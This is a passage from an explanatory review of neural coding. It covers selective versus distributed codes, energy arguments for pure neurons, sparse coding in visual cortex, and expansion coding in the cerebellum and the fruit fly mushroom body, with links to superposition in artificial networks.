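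The 2015 follow-up shows in more detail when this happens. The network had 200 hidden units and repeated lists of up to nine three-letter words in order. It trained on either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words. A unit's selectivity for a letter was the smallest difference in its activity between any word with the letter and any word without it. Selective units appeared only when the network learned lists from the 300-word vocabulary. They covered 23 of the 30 letters on a lenient criterion and 14 on a strict one. When the network processed one word at a time, it used a distributed code with either vocabulary.

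The network trained on lists drawn from 30 words recalled familiar words well but almost always failed on new ones. Bowers and colleagues suggest that it resolved ambiguous blends by guessing the most likely familiar words, which fails for words it has never seen. With 300 words, guessing no longer worked, so the network learned letter units, which also let it repeat new words. Removing a single selective unit caused errors on about 25% of the words containing its letter and almost none of the others. However, only 33 of the 200 units passed even the lenient criterion, and the input and output layers already had one unit per letter, so selective hidden units could copy that separation.

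A network trained only on single items may be unable to combine them. In *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani trained a small network on five input–output pairs and then activated two inputs together. The network never produced the correct combined output, and on average it activated only 38% of the output units that should have been on. The researchers attribute this failure to the distributed code in the network's hidden layer.

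Some distributed codes avoid the catastrophe. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few active parts from a small number of measurements. If at most two items are present, the sum of their patterns identifies them as long as no combination of up to four item patterns cancels out. The patterns in the table fail this condition, because apple plus boat minus cup minus drum is zero. Patterns with graded activity can satisfy it, though recovering the items generally takes more than one linear readout, and noise makes it harder. Large artificial networks appear to add patterns together. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the representation of an image containing an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of the representations of the two.

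### The energy argument

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that specialised cells can use the least energy to carry information, because neurons' firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy.

Suppose two independent variables, x and y, each range evenly from −1 to 1, and a neuron's rate is a weighted sum of them plus a baseline large enough to keep the rate from falling below zero. Two pure neurons can have rates of x + 1 and y + 1. Two mixed neurons can carry the same information with weighted sums of 0.8x − 0.6y and 0.6x + 0.8y. Because x and y are independent, each sum sometimes falls to its minimum of −1.4, the first when x is −1 and y is 1, and the second when both are −1. Both mixed neurons therefore need a baseline of 1.4.

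Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average squared rate, which equals the variance of the rate plus the square of its mean. The variances add up to 2/3 for either pair. The squared means add up to 2 for the pure pair and 3.92 for the mixed pair, so the total energies are about 2.67 and 4.59. The mixed pair therefore uses about 72% more energy and carries no extra information. Their proof extends this result to any number of independent variables, with a constraint that prevents the population from saving energy by not firing.

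In artificial networks trained on six independent variables under the same constraints, single units came to represent single variables. Removing any one of the constraints prevented this separation, and a penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not produce it. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the variables, early layers stayed mixed and later layers separated the variables.

A correction to the paper limits the proof to neurons whose rates are linear in the variables, and a nonlinear code can use less energy. The counterexample has four neurons. One fires in proportion to (x + y)/√2 when that quantity is positive, a second fires in proportion to its size when it is negative, and the other two do the same for (x − y)/√2. Since no neuron needs a baseline, the average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with equally strong readout weights. All four neurons mix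 x and y, but a code with two such neurons for x and two for y also uses 2/3, so energy doesn't favour pure or mixed cells in this case.

Zhou and Klindt prove a version of this result for networks that learn to classify inputs. Each neuron represents one variable if there are exactly as many neurons as variables, the variables are never negative, and the network keeps its activity low. Having equal numbers of neurons and variables leaves no spare neurons for the paired code in the counterexample. With fewer neurons than variables, the result does not apply, and the best code is generally a nonlinear function of the variables.

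Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when a linear code uses the least energy by giving each neuron a single variable. Neurons need a baseline to keep their activity from going negative, and a mixed neuron needs a large one only if its variables reach their worst values together. Suppose a neuron adds two uncorrelated variables, x and y, each with a minimum of −1. If both are sometimes −1 at once, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to its energy use. Two pure neurons would need baselines of 1 each, which add only 2 in total. If x and y are never very low together, so that x + y never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1 and uses less energy than the two pure neurons. The two options use the same energy when the lowest sum is −√2, about −1.41.

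The full condition can be pictured by plotting every situation as a point, with x on one axis and y on the other, and stretching a rubber band around the points. For uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, every neuron should be pure if the band encloses the circle of radius 1 around the centre, and at least some neurons should mix if the band cuts into it. Correlations turn the circle into an ellipse. The best code can be pure even when the variables are not independent, as long as the extreme combinations occur. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from pure to mixed.

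They use this to explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. In one, rewards stayed in fixed places all day, and the grid patterns warped towards them. In the other, the animals spent some periods foraging for randomly placed rewards, and the grid patterns rotated but still represented only position. When rewards are fixed, many combinations of position and reward never occur. In the researchers' simulations, cells for position and reward stayed separate until every simulated room had fixed rewards. The theory fits both experiments well, but the experiments were published before the researchers developed it.

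The theory also assumes that the population represents its variables perfectly, so a combination that almost never occurs can change the best code. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations. Even so, the theory gives a reason for mixing that is unrelated to flexible readouts, since mixed cells could be more efficient when a laboratory task leaves out some combinations. It also suggests how pure cells could look mixed. In a simulation where each unit tracked one of three objects with correlated positions, an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to mix those two.

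Artificial networks often have similar constraints. Many use units that cannot output negative values, and training often penalises large weights, a penalty that Dorrell and colleagues treat as a counterpart of the brain's need to limit energy use.

### Whether neurons' own axes are special

If specialisation matters, the axes of activity space should matter too, since each axis is one neuron. But many population measures don't depend on the axes. Rotating all the points in activity space leaves the embedding dimensionality and participation ratio unchanged, and rotating a linear readout's weights to match keeps its output the same. The pure and mixed pairs in the energy example differ only by a rotation and their baselines.

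In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Khosla, Williams and colleagues tested whether the axes are arbitrary. If they were, a unit in one brain would have no particular counterpart in another, even if the two populations had the same geometry. Matching units one to one would then work no better than matching them after a random rotation. They found that for both images and sounds, human brains and convolutional networks (widely used for recognising images) consistently favoured certain axes, and that the networks' axes partly aligned with the brain's. The brain data came from MRI, so the brain axes are those of voxels, not single neurons. This is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but a mixed response profile that recurs in every brain would also pass the test.

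### Several features within one face area

van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, looked inside the category-selective areas. Four people had each viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes in an MRI scanner. The researchers described each voxel's responses as a sum of a few components that could only add to one another, and kept the components that recurred in all four people. They found eight in the fusiform face area, 20 in a body area and 10 in a scene area. The most consistent component in the face area represented faces, but others represented animals, food and text.

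Weakly selective voxels at the edges of the areas don't seem to explain this variety. If they did, the most selective voxels should have responded to fewer components, but there was little or no such relationship. The correlation was 0.23 in the face area, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero in the other two. The components explained about 30–40% of the variation in the voxels' responses, so they only partly describe what each area does.

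Contier and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using 66 object properties derived from 4.7 million human similarity judgements. These properties predicted activity across the visual system better than categories did. Category-selective regions, especially those for faces and bodies, stood out because they responded strongly to only a few of these properties. On this account, a face area is an extreme case of an arrangement found throughout visual cortex.

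Both results are evidence against the idea that a face area represents only faces, but we can infer less from them about its neurons. Van Dyck and colleagues found that most components formed separate clusters within each area, a pattern that specialised groups of cells lying side by side would produce. A voxel that responds to both faces and food could contain face cells next to food cells, or cells that respond to both. Statistical tests for groups of neurons can distinguish these cases, but they need recordings from single cells.

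## The view that sensory neurons form a sparse code

Sparse coding theorists also expect selective cells, but they try to predict what each cell should respond to from the images an animal sees. They assume that scenes are built from many possible structures, such as edges at every position and angle, and that any small part of a scene contains only a few of them. A layer with one neuron per structure could then describe each part with a few active cells.

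The main test case for this view is the simple cell in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar at one place, one angle and roughly one scale. Its receptive field is the patch of the visual field where it responds, together with the pattern of light and dark in that patch that drives it.

### Writing an image as a sum

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

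I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a dictionary element, which is itself a small image. Each a is the activity of the model neuron that stands for that element, and it changes from patch to patch. They looked for the dictionary and the activities that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term adds up the squared reconstruction error over all the pixels. The second penalizes activity in each neuron, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ the scale of the activity. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for S, with similar results. With all three, the penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in a few neurons than when the same sum of squares is spread across many. For example, activities of 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two activities of about 0.71, but with S = |x| the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to about 1.41.

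Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and the activities change until they settle, according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well element i matches the patch, and is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between elements i and j in the same way. An active neuron therefore inhibits neurons whose elements overlap with its own, and the last term pulls every activity towards zero.

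In the second step, each element changes in proportion to its neuron's activity times the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the size of each element to keep the variance of activity equal across neurons. Without a rule like this, the network could lower the penalty on activity by making the elements larger and the activities smaller.

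### Why a larger dictionary makes responses nonlinear

An overcomplete dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions. For example, a dictionary for two-pixel images could have three elements: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The table gives the activities when S = |x| and the sparsity penalty λ is very small.

| Image | Match with each element (b) | Activities after inference (a) |
|---|---|---|
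| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 |

The third image is the sum of the first two, but the activities it produces are not the sum of theirs. Neuron 1 responds when only the first pixel is lit, but is silent when the second is lit as well. Its match with the image is still 1, but neuron 3 inhibits it by 0.71 × 1.41, which is also 1. With only the first two elements, each image would have a single exact description, and every activity would be a linear function of the pixels, apart from the small pull towards zero.

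Olshausen and Field (1997) made the general form of this argument in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* and suggested that it might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells. In the example, all three neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity for the two pixels, but each is purely selective for its own element.

### What the network learned from natural scenes

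Olshausen and Field first tested their 1996 algorithm on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs beforehand because squared error otherwise gives too much weight to coarse patterns. The dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches. It had fewer elements than the 256 pixels in each patch, but the filter had also weakened the finest detail, so the patches had fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions.

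Nearly all the learned elements were localised, oriented and confined to a range of scales, like the receptive fields of simple cells, but their measurements matched less closely. The elements covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average (an octave is a doubling in the fineness of a pattern), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. The code was also sparser than one with random elements. Kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few are large, was 20 for the learned elements and 7 for the random ones, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance in both cases.

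Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, does much worse. Its components spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority look nothing like known receptive fields. The method uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which can't describe an edge. Both methods preserve information about the image, so this comparison is the best evidence that sparseness contributes something. The sparse coding result does not show that V1 learns this way, and Olshausen and Field did not account for cells that prefer one direction of motion or for the strongly nonlinear cells of later visual areas.

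### Neurons that outnumber their inputs

Superposition and overcomplete sparse codes both have more features than dimensions. In superposition the dimensions are the neurons, so features have to share them, whereas in an overcomplete sparse code the dimensions are those of the input, and each feature has its own neuron.

In the two-pixel example, three elements overlap on two pixels, so the pixels hold the elements in superposition. The matches in the table are weighted sums of the pixels, and they contain interference. For example, the image (1, 0) consists of the first element alone, but its match with the third is 0.71. Competition between the neurons during inference removes this false reading. A sparse autoencoder recodes the activity of an artificial network in a similar way. If V1 forms an overcomplete sparse code, its neurons correspond to the autoencoder's learned directions, and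 the fibres that bring it visual signals correspond to the polysemantic units.

### Sparseness in monkey visual cortex

In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant (2000) recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed each cell short films that imitated what passes through its receptive field as a monkey looks around a scene, and varied the size of the picture. They computed each cell's sparseness across the frames of the film, using the 0-to-1 index described earlier.

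Sparseness averaged 41% when the picture covered only the receptive field, and rose to 52%, 61% and 62% when the picture was two, three and four times as wide. The parts of the picture outside the receptive field do not drive the cell by themselves, but they changed its response to the part inside, suppressing it about 4.5 times as often as they enhanced it. The cells' responses also became less similar, as the average angle between two cells' response profiles across the frames grew from 51° to 67° (90° would mean no similarity).

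The competition in the sparse coding model should have roughly this effect, because a wider view brings in more neurons that can inhibit one another. But a score of 62% is only moderately sparse. A cell that fired equally on 38% of the frames and was silent on the rest would score the same. Part of the score came from brief bursts after each simulated eye movement, and averaging the responses within each fixation lowered the four values to 23%, 34%, 42% and 45%. In 22 cells, random sequences of gratings gave about the same sparseness as the natural films, which suggests the effect does not depend on the special structure of natural scenes.

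Most of Vinje and Gallant's evidence came from recording one cell at a time. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured many cells at once, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. They imaged 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. They counted a neuron as strongly active if its response to an image exceeded half its largest response to any image. On average, an image strongly activated 0.49% of the neurons in the first monkey (about six cells) and 0.42% in the second (about four).

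They also report that each neuron responded strongly to 0.49% and 0.41% of the images, and take this as evidence that selective cells and a sparse population occur together. But the figures agree by arithmetic, because both are the fraction of entries in the same table of neurons and images that pass the same threshold, averaged by column in one case and by row in the other.

Tang and colleagues then tested how much information the strong responses carry. A decoder that used every response identified the image correctly in 54% of trials in one monkey and 38% in the other, where chance was 0.04%. With all but the strongest 0.5% of responses set to zero, it still reached 28% and 21%. Removing only the strongest 0.5% cut accuracy by about half. Strong responses carry a disproportionately large share of the information, but the decoder needed the top 30–40% of responses to reach 99% of its full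 accuracy.

### The cost of firing

Spikes, and the currents they set off in other cells, are among the brain's most energy-intensive processes. Sparse codes convey more information per active neuron. With 1,000 on-off neurons, choosing 500 to be active specifies up to about 995 bits, or 2 bits per active neuron. Choosing 5 specifies about 43 bits, or 8.6 per active neuron. A single active neuron gives the highest ratio, 10 bits, but Vinje and Gallant reject such a local code because it would need an implausible number of neurons. They expect a code between the local and dense extremes.

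Tang and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the cortex's energy budget, that fewer than 1% of neurons in any area can be substantially active at once, which fits their measurement. They add that V1 has at least 200 neurons for every neuron that sends it signals from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, so it has enough neurons for some to have very specialised roles.

A limit on energy doesn't by itself favour a few strongly active cells, though. If the average firing rate is fixed, an exponential distribution of rates can carry the most information, with many low rates, fewer moderate ones and a few high ones. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier recordings in which cells in V1 and inferior temporal cortex came close to this distribution. In such a code, low rates carry information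 too.

### How the choice of cells and threshold changes the answer

The gap between a cell that behaves as if active on 38% of frames and one active for 0.5% of images comes partly from using different measures. A threshold set at half of a cell's maximum response depends on how many images the experimenter shows, because a larger set is more likely to include one that drives the cell unusually hard. A cell with exponentially distributed responses would pass its threshold for about 9% of images in a set of 100, but for only about 2% in a set of 2,250. Tang and colleagues report 0.5%, so their cells were more selective than the exponential cell. They chose this threshold partly because calcium imaging measures weak responses poorly, but the threshold excludes responses that their own decoder needed.

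Other laboratories count responsive neurons differently. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* calls a mouse neuron responsive to an image if its response is statistically significant. Whether a neuron meets that standard depends partly on how many times the image is shown, because averaging more repetitions makes weaker responses detectable.

Measured sparseness also depends on which cells are recorded. Tang and colleagues argue that electrodes have trouble isolating the small, densely packed cells of the upper layers for hours at a time. Their own method found cells by their responses to the stimuli, because many were too dim to see at rest. It therefore missed cells that responded to none of the stimuli, and including them would lower the active fraction further. They also imaged only one layer, where cells may be unusually selective.

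### Cells that fit no standard model

Physiologists built the textbook account of V1 from cells that responded well to some pattern, but such cells can be unrepresentative. The Allen Institute's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, of which less than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others gave some reliable response, though a more specialised one than the model allows. The remaining third were active but did not respond reliably to any of the gratings, photographs or film clips. Whether the mouse was running explained only a little of the variation.

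Very sparse coding could explain the unresponsive third, because a rare feature that a cell is tuned to would seldom appear in three hours of stimuli. The unresponsive cells could also carry signals unrelated to vision, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The textbook model came from cats and monkeys, which have much sharper sight than mice, so the proportions may differ in primates.

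Researchers have since identified some of what the standard models miss. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes mouse neurons, found with the help of machine learning, that respond to differing spatial frequencies and fit neither of the two textbook types of edge cell. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) relate tuning at several stages of the visual system to manifolds, which are continuous families of object or texture images. They report that the alignment is dynamic, whereas sparse coding in its original form gives each neuron one fixed element.

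### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressing feature

Sparse coding models also suggest that a cell should be nearly silent most of the time. Karantzas and colleagues tested this on 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area that responds to shape, texture and colour. They trained a deep network (a "digital twin") to predict each cell's responses to thousands of natural images, and kept the cells it predicted well (98% in V1 and 52% in V4). They then used the network to predict these cells' responses to 1.2 million more images.

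The cells ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all. Karantzas and colleagues classed a cell as non-sparse if the skewness of its responses was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. By that criterion, 315 of the 443 V1 cells and 168 of the 205 V4 cells were non-sparse. These cells fired at a substantial rate even for a blank grey screen. Certain images raised their firing above that baseline and others lowered it, and a cell's ten most suppressing images resembled one another about as much as its ten most exciting ones did. The researchers call this dual-feature selectivity, and they also found it in three visual areas of the mouse.

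Most of the evidence comes from the network's predictions, but in recordings, the test image that the network ranked lowest for a non-sparse cell usually did produce a response below baseline. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that firing varies smoothly between the two features. Similarity to the exciting and suppressing images explained on average 23% of the variation in a non-sparse V4 cell's predicted responses, compared with 4% for similarity to random images. A reviewer whose comments appear with the *Dual-feature selectivity* preprint objected that physiologists already knew that particular images suppress neurons, and doubted that the new term was a major conceptual advance. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with independent recordings of V4 neurons that have both preferred and "anti-preferred" images.

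The original sparse coding model allows negative activities, which a real cell could signal by firing below a baseline. In the model, a negative activity represents the same element with light and dark reversed. Karantzas and colleagues found this reversal between the exciting and suppressing images of simulated simple cells, but in real V1 cells the two kinds of images also differed in angle, scale and texture.

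A cell could carry more information if a second feature pushed its firing below baseline. A noiseless cell that responds to one feature in 10% of images carries 0.47 bits per image. If a second feature suppresses it in another 10% of images, it carries 0.92 bits. Gondur and colleagues suggest that such anti-preferred features double a V4 population's capacity for selectivity. The extra capacity takes energy, because the cell must keep firing when neither feature is present.

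Encoding two features in opposite directions on one neuron is also the simplest form of superposition. If both features appear together, the excitation and suppression can cancel, and the cell fires as though neither were there. This encoding therefore works best when the two rarely occur together. However, V4 as a whole need not be in superposition. Karantzas and colleagues found that features that excite one cell often suppress others, so a readout could use those other cells to separate the two features. Nobody has checked whether the population's distinct features outnumber its neurons.

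## The view that brains expand inputs into a larger layer

In an overcomplete sparse code, the larger layer has to learn which features to represent. David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) proposed that a large layer can be useful without learning anything. They were trying to explain the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that animals rely on for precise movement. Neuroscientists now call this expansion coding, which means recoding an input in a much larger layer of neurons, usually with few active at once.

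### The Marr–Albus theory of the cerebellum

Signals enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which contact granule cells. These tiny cells make up more than half of the neurons in the human brain. According to *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, a mammal's granule cell has two to seven dendrites, most often four, and its shape is strikingly similar in fish, amphibians and reptiles. Each dendrite takes input from one mossy fibre. The granule cells contact Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. In the cat, about 7,000 mossy fibres supply the roughly 200,000 granule cells that contact a single Purkinje cell.

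In the theory, a granule cell fires only if enough of its few inputs are active at once, and inhibitory cells adjust this threshold so that few granule cells fire at any moment. The Purkinje cell is a linear readout, and learning changes only its synapses. Another of its inputs, the climbing fibre, provides the teaching signal. When it fires, the synapses from recently active granule cells change strength. Marr predicted that they would strengthen and Albus that they would weaken, and later experiments mostly supported Albus.

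The granule cell layer reduces the overlap between similar input patterns. Suppose half the mossy fibres are active in any pattern, and each granule cell samples four fibres at random and fires only if all four are active. About one cell in 16 (6%) then fires for each pattern. If two patterns share 80% of their active fibres, a granule cell that fires for one also fires for the other only if all four of its inputs are among the shared fibres, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. The overlap falls from 80% to 41%, so when the Purkinje cell learns a response to one pattern, it disturbs its response to the other much less.

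These granule cells have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like the randomly connected cells in models of prefrontal cortex. The fraction of active cells only partly explains how the granule layer helps learning. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* compared simulated granule layers whose cells had few or many inputs. Activity was about equally sparse in both, but the layer sped up learning only when each cell had few inputs. The proposed explanation is that cells with few inputs are less correlated with each other.

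The Purkinje cell can learn the most associations if single granule cells combine different kinds of signal. *Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells* found granule cells that receive signals about the body's position as well as signals from the pons, which relays information from the cerebral cortex. The proportion of these cells varied between areas. Jörntell and Ekerot had earlier looked for this mixing in another part of the cerebellum and did not find it. These findings therefore support the theory for some regions of the cerebellum but not for all of it.

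### Smell in the fruit fly

The fruit fly has a circuit of the same shape, with few enough neurons to count. Its smell receptor neurons send signals to about 50 glomeruli, small balls of tissue that each collect input from one type of receptor neuron. Projection neurons carry these signals to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and the Kenyon cells converge on a small number of output neurons. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* uses a map of the fly's neural connections to count 51 glomeruli and 126 projection neurons that each make at least 25 synapses in the mushroom body's main input region.

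*Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* puts the number of Kenyon cells that receive smell signals there at about 2,000, while *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding* (2021) uses 2,500. With 2,000 cells, the expansion is about 40-fold if we count glomeruli and 16-fold if we count projection neurons. Projection neurons from the same glomerulus carry similar signals, so the larger figure is a better guide to how much the code can gain. (In the mouse visual system, about 20,000 neurons in the thalamus project to 120,000 to 215,000 in V1, an expansion of only 6-fold to 11-fold.)

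A Kenyon cell has several claw-like dendrites, each of which usually grips the ending of one projection neuron. Researchers usually give the average as about seven claws, and the review *Drosophila olfaction* gives a maximum of about ten. The Kenyon cell itself seems to determine the number. In *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, researchers removed 90% of the projection neurons, which halved the number of endings available, and the Kenyon cells they examined still grew the usual number of claws.

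An odour activates 59% of the projection neurons but only 6% of the Kenyon cells, or about 120 of 2,000. Two unrelated odours would share about seven active Kenyon cells. If 59% of Kenyon cells responded to each odour, they would share about 700. When a smell accompanies a punishment or a reward, dopamine changes the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons. With 6% of cells active, these changes affect few of the synapses that the fly uses for other odours.

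### Whether the wiring is random

In 2013 Sophie Caron and her colleagues traced the inputs of 200 fly Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Each cell combined a different, apparently random set of inputs, with no organisation by odour tuning, anatomy or the cells' developmental origin. If the wiring is random, a given Kenyon cell has no counterpart with the same odour responses in another fly, so each fly has to learn what its own cells' activity means.

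More complete maps have since revealed some structure in this wiring. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) challenged the random-wiring hypothesis, and *Drosophila olfaction* reports that projection neurons carrying food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts. A sample of 200 cells could easily miss a modest bias of this kind. The bias could help the fly tell foods apart, because more cells would respond to particular blends of food odours, but fewer cells would be left for other combinations.

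Kenyon cells that receive visual signals suggest another way that order and randomness can coexist. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* found that these cells also sample their inputs at random, but from a restricted set. Only 469 of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain supply these cells, directly or indirectly. Whether the cerebellum expands its inputs at random is still an open question, and *Cerebellum as a kernel machine* notes that most theories assume it does.

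### How many inputs each cell should have

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) asked how the dimensionality of an expanded layer depends on the number of inputs per cell, using the participation ratio as their measure. If M cells all have the same variance, the ratio simplifies to

PR = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

where r² is the squared correlation between two cells, averaged over all pairs. With 2,000 cells and r² = 0.01, the participation ratio is about 95. Ten times as many cells would raise it only to 99.5, because it can never exceed 1/r², which here is 100. Once a layer is large, its dimensionality depends almost entirely on how different its cells are from one another.

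Giving each cell more inputs allows more distinct combinations but also makes the cells more alike. If each of 2,000 cells copied one of 50 channels, every cell would have 39 duplicates and the participation ratio would be 50. With three inputs per cell, there are 19,600 possible combinations, so nearly every cell can have its own. Further inputs add little variety, while the overlap between cells keeps growing. Two cells with seven random inputs each share about one on average, but with 25 inputs each they share 12 or 13.

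The table shows the result for a simple model in which 50 channels vary independently, each following a bell curve, and each of 2,000 cells adds up a random selection of them with equal weights. A threshold makes each cell fire for 10% of odours. In the last column, an inhibitory signal also cancels the part of each cell's input that reflects the total activity of all the channels.

| Inputs per cell | Participation ratio, no inhibition | Participation ratio, with inhibition |
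|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 190 | 260 |
| 7 | 140 | 300 |
| 10 | 95 | 310 |
| 25 | 15 | 330 |

Without inhibition, a few inputs per cell work best. With perfect inhibition, more inputs keep helping, but seven achieve about 90% of what 25 do, with far fewer synapses. In their fuller analysis, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dimensionality peaks at numbers of inputs that match the anatomy of both Kenyon cells and granule cells. Locusts are an exception, since each of their Kenyon cells appears to receive input from about half of the projection neurons, which in the simple model would work well only with precise inhibition.

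Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring works better than sparse wiring if the synapses onto the expanded layer can learn from an error signal. Backpropagation trains every layer of an artificial network this way, so the advantage of giving each unit few inputs doesn't carry over to most of them. The formula for the participation ratio still applies, since it depends only on the variances and correlations of the units.

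### Why expansion amplifies noise

A brain also has to recognise the same thing when its signals vary. In the granule cell example, two patterns that shared 80% of their active fibres overlapped by only 41% after the expansion. The lower overlap is useful if the patterns come from different things, but a problem if they are noisy versions of the same thing.

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, modelled the effects of expanding inputs into a larger layer. In their model, inputs form clusters, each with a centre, such as the typical response to one odour, and noisy variations around it. A readout has to learn which of two categories each cluster belongs to. They measured noise as the distance between a noisy pattern and its centre, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. In a 2015 lecture, Sompolinsky gave an example in which one layer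 of random connections raises the noise from 0.2 to about 0.6.

Noise increases more when fewer cells are active, because the cells it switches on or off then make up a larger share of the active ones, as Mao and Ryali explain in their course slides, *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*. Very dense codes, however, make the centres of some clusters overlap more than they would by chance. A random projection from 100 neurons to 1,000 can give activity that spans 1,000 dimensions, but the variance remains concentrated along 100 of them. Sparser activity reduces the overlaps. Together, these two effects produce an optimal coding level, the fraction of cells active. In the examples Sompolinsky showed, error rises gently when the code is denser than this and is high when it is very sparse.

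As the layer gains cells, the error falls to zero if the inputs are noiseless but levels off if they are noisy. A high participation ratio doesn't guarantee a good code, because noise can also spread across many dimensions. The same caution applies to a wide layer in an artificial network if its inputs vary in ways irrelevant to the task.

The brain could do better if its connections reflected the clusters. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that when the synapses encode the cluster structure and activity is very sparse, both the noise and the excess overlaps shrink. They linked the centre of each cluster to its own random set of active cells. Mao and Ryali point out that this assumes the circuit already has detailed information about every centre, arguably more than category labels would provide, and that the advantage disappears as the number of clusters grows. The result is best read as showing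 what learned connections could achieve, since it doesn't explain how a brain would learn them.

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simplified version of this scheme. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) analyses a random linear map into a much higher dimension, after which only the positions of the k largest values are kept. Sinha and Tosh, in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, show that a simple linear function of such a code can estimate how densely data points fall around any input. Training a sparse autoencoder shapes its connections so that each unit stands for one feature, whereas the fly's random expansion makes each Kenyon cell mix several channels.

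### Removing the fly's inhibition

In 2014 Lin, Miesenböck and their colleagues tested whether sparse activity helps flies learn to tell odours apart. Each mushroom body has one large inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron. They showed that Kenyon cells excite it and that it inhibits them in return. When they disrupted this loop, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour and the responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones.

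The theory predicts this, because dissimilar odours activate sets of projection neurons that differ enough to remain distinct even in a dense code. The results with dissimilar odours also show that the flies could still smell and learn. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a recording alone.

However, the intervention changed more than sparseness. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) found in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* that the APL neuron normalises responses to odours where projection neurons meet Kenyon cells. Without it, the Kenyon cells' responses may also vary more with odour strength. In fly larvae, *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that silencing the APL neuron impaired learning even in a task that did not seem to require telling odours apart, although the larvae still responded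 normally to the odour and the sugar reward. The researchers suggest that larvae need sparse activity to separate an odour from its background. A more general role for the APL neuron in learning would also explain the result. Artificially activating the neuron, which should silence the Kenyon cells, also impaired learning, so a code can have too few active cells.

### Dense activity in granule cells

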